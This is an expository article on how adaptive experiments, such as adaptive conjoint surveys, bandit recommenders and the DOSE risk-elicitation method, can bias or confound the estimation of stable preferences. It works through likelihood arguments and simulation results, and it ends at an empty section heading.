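# Identifying stable preferences from adaptive experiments that steer choices

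## Preferences, adaptive questions and the ways an experiment can steer

In a preference experiment, researchers offer a subject some options, record which one the subject picks, and infer from the picks what the subject values. In an adaptive experiment, each new question depends on the answers so far. Market researchers use adaptive questions to find out which product features matter to buyers, economists use them to measure attitudes to risk, and websites use them to decide what to recommend next. The subject is usually a person, but researchers now also give such choices to AI language models.

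Choosing each question based on the subject's earlier answers saves time, but the questions may change later answers. The data can then mix preferences the subject already had with behaviour that the procedure produced. Whether an analyst can separate the two depends on the experiment's design and on what the analyst is willing to assume about how the subject chooses.

### Inferring preferences from choices

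Economists call the inference from choices to values revealed preference. In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, option A counts as at least as good as option B if the subject picks A from some set that also contains B. This requires consistent choices. The usual requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a subject who picks A when B is available must not pick B and reject A from another set containing both. Sensible people sometimes violate it. In the encyclopedia's example, a guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the friend from the added option.

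Scholars disagree about what a preference is. Some economists treat it as only a summary of choice patterns, while others hold that it is a state of mind that causes choices. A third group argues that people construct many preferences when asked about them. For measurement, it is enough to define a stable preference as a fixed set of values that governs a subject's choices throughout the experiment, apart from random error. This definition applies equally well to a person or a language model, but it assumes that these values stay fixed. Subjects who construct their preferences as they answer may have no stable preferences to measure.

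Choices alone cannot identify a preference, even a perfectly stable one. Complete indifference is compatible with any behaviour, so the analyst has to restrict the candidate preferences before starting. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) prove that, under fairly weak restrictions, pairwise choices converge on a single preference as their number grows. Their proof covers two set-ups. In one, the experimenter fixes the pairs in advance and the subject never errs. In the other, the pairs are random and the subject sometimes errs, but picks the better option more than half the time. Neither set-up lets the pairs depend on earlier answers.

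### Random error and the logit formula

Most applied work allows for error through the random-utility model. The subject attaches a value $v_j$ to each option $j$, a random error $\varepsilon_j$ gets added, and the subject picks the option with the highest total. The choice probabilities then depend on the distribution of the errors. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the most common case, in which the errors are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution. With two options the result is the logit formula:

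$$P(\text{option 1}) = \frac{e^{v_1}}{e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_1-v_2)}}$$

The formula gives a 50% chance of choosing the first option when the two values are equal, 73% when the first is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Because the logarithm of the odds equals $v_1-v_2$, we can also use choice frequencies to estimate the difference in values. We can't estimate the values themselves, since adding 10 to both leaves the frequencies unchanged. The difference is measured relative to the spread of the errors, so a subject with strong preferences and large errors can choose with the same frequencies as one with weak preferences and small errors.

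Normally distributed errors give a slightly different formula, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The logit version is also called the Bradley–Terry model, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that it is used to fine-tune ChatGPT and other language models on human feedback. Language models can also be the subjects, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which gives them forced choices between two outcomes and records the probability of each answer.

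The logit formula assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. This well-known weakness matters for any experiment that changes the options as it goes. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus starts running that is identical except for its paint. The formula keeps the odds of car against red bus even, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time, with driving falling from 50% to 33%. But driving should stay near 50%. An analyst who trusted the formula and saw the commuter still driving half the time would conclude that the commuter had come to like cars more.

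Random-looking data can also come from differences between subjects. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates lasting differences in preference between subjects (heterogeneity) from variation in one person's answers to the same question. If 62% of a crowd picks option 1, every member may lean mildly towards it, or 62% may always want it while the rest never do.

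### Menus, histories and design rules

The menu $X_t$ is the set of options offered at question $t$, and $d_t$ is the subject's choice from it. The history $H_t$ consists of all menus and choices before question $t$. The symbol $\theta$ denotes the subject's preferences; in the logit model it is the list of values $v_j$.

A fixed design sets every menu before the first answer, while an adaptive design uses the history to choose the next menu. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) finds both in laboratory experiments where subjects spend a budget. The design rule $Q$ is the function that turns a history into the next menu, or into a probability for each possible menu. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) calls the same function a "policy".

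Adaptive questions can measure a preference much faster than fixed ones. Suppose the fewest grapes a subject would accept for an orange is somewhere between 0 and 100, and the subject never errs. Seven evenly spaced offers, fixed in advance, narrow that number to a range of about 12 grapes. Seven adaptive offers, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to a range of less than one grape.

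Halving fails when subjects make mistakes, because after one wrong answer the search stays in the wrong half. Bayesian designs avoid this by keeping a probability for every candidate $\theta$ and updating it after each answer. They then pick the menu with the greatest expected information gain, roughly the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about $\theta$; *JADAI* (2025) gives the formula. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) calls choosing one question at a time greedy and myopic, because a question that yields little information now may make a later question more informative.

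Which questions are best also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, describe each choice as narrowing the set of utility functions the subject could have, and let the analyst decide how much to value each narrowing. An analyst who only needs to know whether a subject dislikes risk gains nothing from learning by how much. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) also fits its questions to a goal, which is to find the single best option. Its method re-ranks the options after every answer and searches down from the top for the next comparison, without trying to estimate every value equally well.

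Most of these methods assume a single fixed $\theta$. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) is unusually explicit about this, assuming a unique true utility function and no error in the subject's responses.

### Identification and precision

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data, seen as a function of the unknown preferences. For an experiment with $T$ questions it is a product with two factors per question, one for how the menu arose and one for how the subject answered:

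$$L(\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(X_t \mid H_t)\; P(d_t \mid X_t, H_t, \theta)$$

If the subject has a stable preference, answers only according to it, and makes independent errors, then the history $H_t$ drops out of the second factor, and the answer depends only on the present menu and $\theta$.

A preference is identified if unlimited data from the design would fit only one value of it. For this to hold, different values of the unknown must imply different distributions of the observable data (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). Precision is a separate property, which describes how close an estimate from limited data is likely to be to the true value. If a subject picks option 1 over option 2 with probability 62%, a hundred independent answers estimate that probability with a standard error of about five percentage points, and ten thousand reduce the error to about half a point. But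 if the design never offers option 3, no number of answers about options 1 and 2 will reveal its value. Lewbel adds that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

Heterogeneity makes preferences harder to identify. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), choice frequencies in random-utility models do not in general determine a unique distribution of preferences. For example, in one town, half the people rank four films A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another town, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. For any menu of these films, the share of people choosing each film is the same in both towns. An analyst can tell the towns apart only by following individuals from one menu to the next. People who pick A over B also pick C over D in the first town, but D over C in the second. Individual histories therefore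 hold information that pooled frequencies lack, which is one reason to use them despite the problems they cause.

### Bandit algorithms

Many adaptive systems try to serve the subject well while learning, often with a bandit algorithm. In the basic version, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) presents first, the algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a reward for that option only, such as whether a reader clicked on a headline. It has to balance picking the option with the best record so far, to earn reward now (exploitation), against trying less familiar options that may turn out to be better (exploration). The basic version assumes that each option's reward distribution never changes, which for a recommender amounts to assuming that its audience has stable preferences.

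Upper confidence bound algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average reward and pick the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an option is tried more often. In Slivkins's version, with 1,000 rounds in all, the bonus is 0.19 for an option tried 400 times and 0.37 for one tried 100 times. An option with a 20% success rate over 100 trials therefore scores 0.57 and beats one with a 30% success rate over 400 trials, which scores 0.49.

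Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The third option has succeeded only 40% of the time, but five trials are too few to rule out that it is the best.

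Both algorithms are examples of the design rule $Q$. Given a history, the upper confidence bound algorithm selects one next option (ties aside), while Thompson sampling gives each option a probability of being selected.

### Three ways to steer

An adaptive experiment can select which menus the subject sees. It can also change how the subject would answer a given menu, an effect called carry-over. And it can give the subject a reason to answer strategically, choosing against a present preference to get better menus later. Selection can be harmless, but carry-over and strategic answering change what the experiment measures.

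Selection enters the likelihood through its first factor. If the record is complete and the analyst's model of choice is right, that factor is the same for every $\theta$ and does not affect which $\theta$ fits best. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compared adaptive with random question selection for risky choices. Both reached the same best-fitting answer when the model was right, and adaptive selection got there faster, but it could give systematically larger errors when the model was wrong.

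Simple averages are less reliable than the likelihood argument might suggest. Slivkins mentions an algorithm that tries an option twice, tries it a third time only if both attempts failed, and then drops it. If the option succeeds half the time, its recorded success rate will average 54% over many runs, because only runs that start with two failures get a third try, which can raise their rate but not lower it. The choice of which options to show also limits what a subject can reveal. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied software that generates its interface and asks users how they want it. When it asked, 79% of users' preference actions picked one of the alternatives on display, and over three sessions the researchers could not identify interface preferences stable and specific enough to reuse.

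Carry-over changes the second factor, because the answer now depends on the history. Suppose a subject's value for option 1 exceeds that for option 2 by 0.5. The logit formula gives a 62% chance of choosing option 1. If earlier questions have made option 1 more attractive, adding 0.6 to the difference, the chance rises to 75%. An analyst who ignores carry-over would infer a value difference of 1.1 from that 75%, more than twice the stable preference. More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number, because a preference of 0.5 with a carry-over of 0.6 predicts exactly the same answers as a preference of 1.1 with none. Answers from before the carry-over set in could separate the two, if the analyst has them.

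A rise between early and late answers does not prove carry-over, though. Suppose half of all subjects choose option 1 with probability 90%, the other half choose it with probability 10%, and these probabilities never change. At the first question, 50% of subjects choose option 1. The design then repeats the question only to the subjects who chose option 1. Nine in ten of them belong to the first group, and 82% choose option 1 again. The whole increase comes from selection and heterogeneity, but an analyst who assumes that all subjects are alike will mistake it for an effect of the first choice on the second.

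Strategic answering occurs only when the subject looks ahead. Suppose the subject with the value difference of 0.5 believes that picking option 2 now will bring better menus later, and values that prospect at 0.8. The total then favours option 2 by 0.3, and the chance of choosing option 1 drops to 43%. The analyst infers a mild preference for option 2, although the subject likes option 1 more. The size of the shift depends on the subject's beliefs about $Q$, so a subject with a fixed $\theta$ may answer the same menu differently under two design rules.

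## Product surveys that choose each question from earlier answers

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for estimating how much each feature adds to a product's value. Market researchers call this amount the feature's partworth. A respondent compares whole products, such as a laptop bag with a handle and a logo against a cheaper bag with neither, and the analyst uses many such comparisons to estimate the partworths of the handle, the logo and the price difference. In the simplest model, a product's value is the sum of its partworths, so the list of partworths is the $\theta$ that the analyst wants to estimate.

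Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible products, too many to compare in one sitting. Adaptive conjoint analysis therefore chooses the comparisons separately for each respondent. Sawtooth Software's *What Is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis?* dates the company's first version to 1985 and describes it as the most widely used conjoint technique of the 1990s. Surveys that ask for simple choices have since overtaken it.

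The interview starts with direct questions about how much each feature matters to the respondent, known as self-explicated questions. The program then shows pairs of products, and the respondent indicates on a numerical scale which is better and by how much. After each answer, the program re-estimates the partworths by least squares and looks for two products as close as possible in estimated value to show next, a rule called utility balance. It also has to keep the design varied, so Sawtooth Software's *Choosing the Next Paired-Comparison Question* adds constraints such as showing each pair of features equally often.

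The argument for utility balance is that analysts learn little from questions with obvious answers, such as whether someone prefers a better bag at a lower price. Researchers who compare language models on pairs of outcomes favour near-ties for the same reason. When answers are numerical, though, near-ties make the size of the partworths harder to estimate. If every pair were an exact tie, every answer would be zero apart from error, and doubling all the partworths would fit the data just as well, so no number of questions could identify their size. Real surveys never reach perfect balance, but they lose some precision as they approach it.

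### How near-ties inflate the estimates

The rule can also bias the estimates. Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed this in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* by simulating 1,000 respondents with identical partworths for ten features, ranging from 10 to 100. Sawtooth's algorithm picked 20 paired questions for each respondent, whose answers contained random errors averaging zero. All ten estimates were too high. The feature worth 10 got an estimate of 11.8 (18% too high), and the feature worth 100 got 111.6 (12% too high).

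The estimated partworths were too high by different percentages, which matters because a company cares about the value of a feature relative to money. A price cut of $30 had a true partworth of 20 and an estimated one of 23.6. The partworth of the most valuable feature, a "boot" on the bag, rose by a smaller percentage, so the estimates valued the boot at $142 when it was worth $150 to buyers. A manufacturer relying on these estimates would wrongly leave out the boot if adding it cost $145.

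The simulated respondents had fixed preferences and unbiased errors, so the bias must come from how the program chose the questions. Hauser and Toubia prove this for a product with two features, with the details in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*. Let the true partworths be $w_1$ and $w_2$, with $w_1$ the larger but less than twice $w_2$. The most balanced first question compares a product that has only feature 1 with a product that has only feature 2. The answer is

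$$a = w_1 - w_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the respondent's error. The second question measures one feature by itself, and the most balanced choice is whichever feature now looks less valuable.

If $a$ is negative, feature 1 looks less valuable, so the program asks about feature 1. The respondent answers with a fresh error $\varepsilon_1$, which gives the estimate $\hat w_1 = w_1 + \varepsilon_1$. The estimate for feature 2 follows by subtraction:

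$$\hat w_2 = \hat w_1 - a = w_2 + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon.$$

Since $w_1$ is really the larger, $a$ can be negative only if $\varepsilon$ is negative. Subtracting a negative error pushes $\hat w_2$ up.

If $a$ is zero or positive, the program asks about feature 2 instead and gets $\hat w_2 = w_2 + \varepsilon_2$. This time feature 1 follows by addition:

$$\hat w_1 = \hat w_2 + a = w_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon.$$

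The most negative values of $\varepsilon$ cannot occur in this case, because they would have made $a < 0$. The remaining values average more than zero, so $\hat w_1$ is too high.

Over many respondents, the average biases are

$$\text{bias}(\hat w_1) = \int_{w_2-w_1}^{\infty} \varepsilon f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad \text{bias}(\hat w_2) = -\int_{-\infty}^{w_2-w_1} \varepsilon f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

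where $f$ is the probability density of the error. Because $\varepsilon$ averages zero overall, the two biases are equal. Equal amounts are a larger share of the smaller partworth, which is the pattern in the simulation. With true partworths of 30 and 20 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 20, both estimates are 7 too high on average. They come out at 37 and 27, so the first feature looks 37% more valuable than the second when it is really 50% more valuable.

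Hauser and Toubia explain the general case as a winner's curse. In an auction for something worth the same to everyone, the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated it most. Similarly, a program that searches for the closest pair tends to find one whose difference it has underestimated. Suppose two candidate pairs both have a true difference of 10, and the program independently predicts either 5 or 15 for each, with equal chance. It picks the pair with the smaller prediction, which is 5 three times in four and so averages 7.5, while the respondent's answer will average 10. The program treats the gap as information about the partworths and adjusts its estimates of them, on balance upwards.

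Several further simulations support this explanation. The average bias was 4.2 points with utility balance and 0.1 without it. The bias also disappeared when the researchers allowed only pairs with the same number of features on each side, where an unexpected answer raises some partworths and lowers others. It disappeared too when they kept the adaptive questions but replaced the errors in the answers with new ones, because the questions could not depend on the new errors.

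They also found that the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. An analyst comparing estimates from early and late in the survey could therefore conclude that respondents had come to care more about the features, even though their preferences had not changed.

### Evidence from real respondents

Hauser and Toubia used data from real respondents in an earlier survey about laptop bags. The survey had randomly assigned 88 people to a fixed design, in which features vary independently of one another, and 80 to the adaptive design. Partworths estimated from 16 questions per person were on average 42% larger in the adaptive group. The estimated value of a handle was about $16 in the fixed group and about $28 in the adaptive group, so a company that would have to charge $20 for a handle could make a different decision depending on which design it used.

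The authors call this comparison only suggestive. The two groups were small and may have had different preferences, and both sets of estimates contain response error. The percentage increase was not significantly larger for the smaller partworths, and three of the ten partworths were lower in the adaptive group. The average gap is also much larger than the 12–18% bias in the simulations, so the winner's curse probably accounts for only part of it.

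Another possible cause is that the questions changed how people answered. Hauser and Toubia cite a suggestion by Paul Green and colleagues that respondents try to use the whole answer scale, which would exaggerate small differences when the options in every pair are closely matched. They also found 16% more response error in the adaptive questions than in the fixed ones. This goes against the hope that harder questions make people answer more carefully, and suggests that a design rule can affect the answers as well as the menus. Hauser and Toubia still judged the practical damage modest, because the simulated bias was no larger than ordinary response error and would matter only for decisions that depend on precise partworths.

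Differences between respondents cause a separate bias, which can run in the opposite direction. In the two-feature survey, the program measures feature 1 by itself only for people who seem to value it less than feature 2. Suppose people's values for each feature are spread evenly between 20 and 80, with an average of 50. Even if nobody makes errors, the people who get the question about feature 1 value it at 40 on average. When Hauser and Toubia simulated a varied population and ran one regression on everybody's answers, the partworths came out 41% too low. Giving the same questions to newly drawn respondents removed this bias, because the questions no longer matched the tastes of the people answering them.

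### The reply from the likelihood principle

Two years later Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued that an analyst who uses a likelihood-based method can ignore the problem. They relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. In adaptive conjoint analysis the earlier answers fully determine the next question, so given those answers, the probability of that question is one whatever the partworths are. Multiplying the likelihood by one doesn't change it, so the analyst can treat the questions as if they had been fixed in advance.

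They acknowledge the bias and illustrate it in the 2007 conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software (2008) with a survey of three questions. The true partworths are 1 and 2, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. The first two questions measure each feature separately. If both answers have the same sign, the third question measures the difference between the features, and otherwise it measures their sum, so it always measures the combination that looks closer to zero. Over many simulated surveys of 1,000 people, the separate estimates for each person average about 1.2 and 2.4, both 20% too high.

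They object to using bias as the standard. Bias is an estimator's average error over many hypothetical datasets, but a market researcher has one dataset and wants to know what follows from it. They acknowledge that whether the bias matters depends on whether one is a Bayesian.

In this example, a single regression on all 3,000 answers would remove nearly all of the bias. Averaging a thousand separate estimates does not remove it, because each person's estimate rests on only three answers and tends to err in the same direction. The large regression works because the error in each answer is unrelated to the question being answered, even though it can influence which question comes next. So even an analyst who rejects the likelihood principle can get the right numbers, at least when the respondents are all alike. When they differ, the analysis also has to include the distribution of preferences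 in the population.

The reply holds only if the analyst keeps every answer that influenced the choice of questions. Hauser and Toubia had not met this condition in their simulations, where they used the self-explicated answers to choose the pairs and then left those answers out of the estimation. In their next study, *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) surveyed about 2,250 wine consumers and kept those answers in, citing Liu and colleagues as the reason.

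### When the design rule drops out

*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to surveys and recommenders in which people choose from menus that depend on their earlier choices. Recommenders usually favour what a person seems to like, for example by offering more public transport, while adaptive surveys often make the chosen option worse to see whether the respondent will switch. In both cases, the options people see become correlated with their preferences. Standard models that let preferences vary between people assume no such correlation, and earlier studies disagreed about whether the estimates could be trusted.

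Take one person with preferences $\theta$ who sees three menus. The first menu is exogenous, meaning that the system picks it without any information about the person's preferences. The probability of the whole record, given that first menu, is

$$P(d_1 \mid X_1, \theta)\; Q(X_2 \mid X_1, d_1)\; P(d_2 \mid X_2, \theta)\; Q(X_3 \mid X_1, d_1, X_2, d_2)\; P(d_3 \mid X_3, \theta).$$

Only the $P$ terms, which describe the choices, contain $\theta$. The person's preferences affect the second menu only through the first choice $d_1$, which is recorded.

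This remains true for a recommender that estimates the person's preferences before picking a menu, since it computes the estimate from the recorded history. It also holds for Thompson sampling, where the next menu depends only on the record and the algorithm's own random draws. (Simple averages from bandit data can still be biased, as the case of a comic-strip recommender will show.)

The analyst does not know $\theta$ for each person and instead assumes a population distribution $f(\theta \mid \mu, \Omega)$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Omega$, the quantities to estimate. One person's contribution to the likelihood is then an average over all the preferences that person might have. Because the $Q$ terms do not contain $\theta$, they can move outside the integral:

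$$L(\mu, \Omega) = \left[\prod_{t=2}^{T} Q(X_t \mid H_t)\right] \int \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(d_t \mid X_t, \theta)\right] f(\theta \mid \mu, \Omega)\, d\theta.$$

Taking logarithms turns the first bracket into a separate sum that is the same for every $\mu$ and $\Omega$. This sum shifts the curve up or down without moving its peak, so the analyst can drop it and doesn't need to know the design rule.

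The argument holds only if the start is exogenous, the estimation includes every later menu and choice, and the pool of possible menus is independent of the person's preferences. Danaf and colleagues point out that the last condition can fail in ordinary surveys. For instance, a travel survey cannot offer car trips to someone without a driving licence, and people's feelings about cars influence whether they get a licence.

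### Dropping the first menus

Now suppose the analyst discards the first menu and choice. The record begins with $X_2$, and its probability has to cover all the first menus and first choices that could have led to it:

$$q(X_2 \mid \theta) = \sum_{X_1} p(X_1) \sum_{d_1} P(d_1 \mid X_1, \theta)\; Q(X_2 \mid X_1, d_1),$$

where $p(X_1)$ is the probability of each possible first menu. This term contains $\theta$, because the unrecorded choice depended on it, so it has to stay inside the integral. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the people who saw $X_2$ are a random sample of the population.

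The earlier example of two equal groups, who pick option 1 with probabilities of 90% and 10%, shows how large the error can be. When the system repeated the question only to those who had picked option 1, 82% picked it again. Suppose an analyst knows the two probabilities but has only the second answers. If the analyst treats them as coming from a random sample, the estimate will be that 90% of the population belongs to the first group. Including the first answers moves the peak of the likelihood to the correct 50%. The analyst could also get 50% from the second answers alone by including the missing term, which accounts for members of the two groups reaching the second question with probabilities of 90% and 10%. In a real survey, this requires summing over every menu and answer that might have come before, which is rarely practical.

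Economists call this the initial-conditions problem, which Heckman described in 1981 for data that begin after a process has started. It arises only when people's preferences differ. If everyone had the same preferences, those who reached the second question would be no different from the rest, and losing the first answers would only make the estimates less precise.

Danaf and colleagues measured the damage in a simulation of 10,000 people choosing monthly travel plans. Each person saw 16 menus, each offering three plans and the option of buying none. The system picked the first two menus at random. From the third menu on, it estimated each person's preferences from their earlier choices and showed the three plans, out of ten, that it expected them to like best. Values are in hundreds of dollars a month. The true mean for access to public transport is 1.0, so people would pay $100 a month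 for it on average.

| Quantity | True value | Menus 1–16 | Menu 3 only | Menus 3–16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean value of public transport | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.911 | 1.001 |
| Mean value of bike sharing | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.909 | 0.503 |
| Mean value of having any plan (constant) | −0.500 | −0.507 | 0.994 | −0.417 |
| Size of random errors (log scale) | −1.000 | −0.996 | −0.792 | −0.948 |
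| Variance in value of public transport | 2.000 | 2.053 | 8.539 | 1.847 |
| Variance of the constant | 1.000 | 1.027 | 50.964 | 1.202 |

With all 16 menus, the estimate for public transport was 0.985, about one standard error from the true value. The third menu alone gave 1.911, nearly twice the true value. Adding back just the two random menus before it gave 0.960, which removed almost all of the error, so the larger amount of data in the full record does not explain the difference.

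The errors shrank as the analysis included more of the later menus. The estimate for public transport fell to 1.331 with menus 3 and 4, to 1.041 with menus 3 to 8, and to 1.001 with menus 3 to 16. Later menus depend partly on choices that the analyst has kept, so the missing choices matter less. Even with menus 3 to 16, the constant was off by four standard errors, the size of the random errors by more than six, and the two variances in the table by about four or five. An analyst who checked only the mean value of public transport would miss these errors.

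Whether an estimate is too high or too low can also depend on the design rule. In a second simulation, the system recommended the three plans most similar to the last one chosen. Using the third menu alone again gave nearly double the true value for public transport, but the constant was too low instead of too high, as it had been under the first rule. Danaf and colleagues have no general proof that errors shrink with more menus, and they warn against relying on the pattern elsewhere.

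Analysts can easily drop early answers without noticing. They might use a screening question to decide which options to show and then leave the screening answers out of the analysis. A survey that alternates between urban and suburban trips creates the same problem if the analyst fits a separate model to each type of trip.

Thomas Otter, in the Sawtooth Software proceedings, found this problem in a newer kind of adaptive interview. Respondents first build their ideal laptop, then sort similar laptops into acceptable and unacceptable, and then choose among the acceptable ones. An analyst who studies only the last stage, which looks like an ordinary choice survey, lacks the answers that determined which laptops appeared in it.

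A company with too many records to analyse can keep the complete histories of a random subset of users, which is much safer than keeping everyone's recent choices. It cannot do this if its oldest logs begin after personalisation did. Danaf and colleagues suggest looking for outside variables that could correct the estimates, such as the contents of menus that the system did not personalise, but leave the search for later work.

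### If preferences move during the survey

All of this assumes that the choice model is right, and in particular that preferences stay fixed. Danaf and colleagues state this assumption and say their analysis can cover changing preferences only if the model explicitly includes the change. They name learning and fatigue as reasons this might be needed.

Carry-over would enter through the $P$ terms. For a choice between two options, the logit formula becomes

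$$P(\text{option 1} \mid H_t, \theta, \gamma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_1 - v_2 + \gamma\, c(H_t))}},$$

where $c(H_t)$ summarises the relevant part of the history, such as how often the subject has already picked option 1, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the effect. The $Q$ terms contain neither $\theta$ nor $\gamma$, so they drop out exactly as before. But an analyst who leaves out $\gamma$ is now maximising the wrong function. The cancellation means that the design rule needs no model of its own, and it does nothing to correct a wrong model of the subject.

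Fixed preferences can explain the figures in the two-group example, but so can a population in which everyone starts out indifferent and picking option 1 raises its relative value by 1.5 on the logit scale. The design rule is the same in both accounts, and both fit the complete record equally well, so keeping all the data does not help tell them apart.

Asking a third question of the people who picked option 1 twice would not distinguish fixed preferences from carry-over either. With fixed preferences, 89% would pick option 1 again, but carry-over would produce the same share if its effect grew to 2.1 after the second choice. The analyst could rule out that growth only with an assumption about how carry-over builds up.

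An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making part of the history random. Suppose a random half of the subjects first choose between option 1 and something nobody wants, so nearly all of them pick option 1. Everyone then chooses between options 1 and 2. If preferences are fixed, about half of each group will pick option 1. If picking it once raises its value by 1.5, about 82% of the first group will pick it, compared with 50% of the others. Chance decided who got the easy first question, so prior differences in taste cannot explain such a gap.

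Conjoint surveys with random menus already allow some checks of this kind. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) tests whether the order of two products affects the choice between them and whether people answer differently as they tire. The travel-plan simulation could not provide such evidence because its 10,000 simulated people were given fixed preferences.

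## Adaptive measurement of attitudes to risk and delay

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a multiple price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between the same lottery and a sure amount that rises from row to row. The row where a person switches from the lottery to the sure amount shows roughly what the lottery is worth to them. Similar tables measure attitudes to delay by offering a choice between money now and money later. One careless switch changes the whole estimate, and measuring attitudes to losses takes two tables, in which a person's answers may contradict each other.

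*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the tables with a short series of two-option choices. Its method, Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), is a Bayesian design that selects the question with the greatest expected information gain, whereas an adaptive conjoint interview selects near-ties.

### How DOSE picks a question

DOSE starts from a formula for how people value money. A gain of $x$ dollars adds $x^\rho$ to a person's utility, and a loss of $x$ dollars subtracts $\lambda x^\rho$. Someone with $\rho$ below 1 dislikes risk when only gains are at stake. Someone with $\lambda$ above 1 is loss-averse, so a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. Someone with $\lambda$ below 1 is loss-tolerant. Each month of delay multiplies the value of a payment by $\delta$.

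The value $V$ of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. Choices then follow the logit formula, except that a parameter $\mu$, which measures the person's consistency, multiplies the difference in value. A higher $\mu$ means fewer mistakes. The unknown $\theta$ is therefore a list of four numbers, $(\rho, \lambda, \delta, \mu)$. DOSE gives each candidate list $\theta_k$ a probability $p_k$, the same for all candidates at the start. For every question $X$ that it could ask next, it calculates the expected information gain:

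$$I(X) = \sum_k p_k \sum_a P(a \mid X, \theta_k)\,\log\frac{P(a \mid X, \theta_k)}{\sum_j p_j\,P(a \mid X, \theta_j)}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. The fraction compares the probability of an answer under one candidate with its average probability under all of them. If every candidate gives the same prediction, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the question is worthless. The program asks the question with the highest $I(X)$, updates the $p_k$ by Bayes' rule, and repeats the calculation.

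Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely at the start. One is risk-neutral ($\rho = 1$) and would exchange a 50% chance of $10 for $5. The other is risk-averse ($\rho = 0.5$) and would exchange it for $2.50. Both have $\mu = 2$. The program can offer this lottery against one of three sure amounts:

| Sure amount | Chance that the risk-neutral person takes the lottery | Chance that the risk-averse person takes the lottery | Expected information (bits) |
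| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | over 99.9% | 76% | 0.13 |
| $3.50 | 95% | 36% | 0.32 |
| $9.00 | under 0.1% | 6% | 0.03 |

A question that identified the correct candidate with certainty would provide 1 bit of information. The program offers $3.50 because the two candidates' predictions differ most for that choice. If the subject takes the lottery, the probability of risk neutrality rises from 50% to $0.95/(0.95+0.36)$, or 73%. If the subject takes the $3.50, it falls to 7%.

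Suppose the subject is risk-averse but took the lottery by mistake. If the next question separates the candidates as well as the first did and the subject takes the sure amount, the probability of risk aversion rises from 27% to 84%. A halving search would have ruled out risk aversion after the first answer and could not have reconsidered it.

The update needs no correction for how DOSE chose the questions, for the same reason that the design rule drops out of the likelihood in conjoint surveys. *Bernstein–von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* proves that the influence of the starting probabilities fades as answers accumulate, as it does with independent data.

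### Accuracy on known preferences

Chapman and colleagues first tested DOSE on existing data from 120 students, who had each made 140 choices between lotteries and sure amounts. The program picked a question, looked up the student's answer, and picked the next. After 20 questions, its estimates were on average 12% away from those based on all 140 answers. With 20 questions in random order, the gap was 21–22%, and matching DOSE took about 50 random questions. Both sets of estimates used the same formula, so the test measures speed and can't show whether the formula describes the students well.

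They then simulated 10,000 people with known preferences. Twenty DOSE questions estimated risk aversion with an average error of 15%, compared with 37% for a price list and 35% for a task in which people pick one of six lotteries. For loss aversion, the errors were 15% for DOSE and 36% for price lists. Even ten DOSE questions did better than the other methods, with errors of 21%. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, again estimated that DOSE was about twice as accurate.

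The simulation favours DOSE because the simulated people had fixed preferences and made exactly the kind of errors that DOSE assumes. Price lists may do worse in practice because real people switch unusually often at the first row, the last row or the midpoint of the lottery, a habit that the simulation left out.

### A survey repeated after six months

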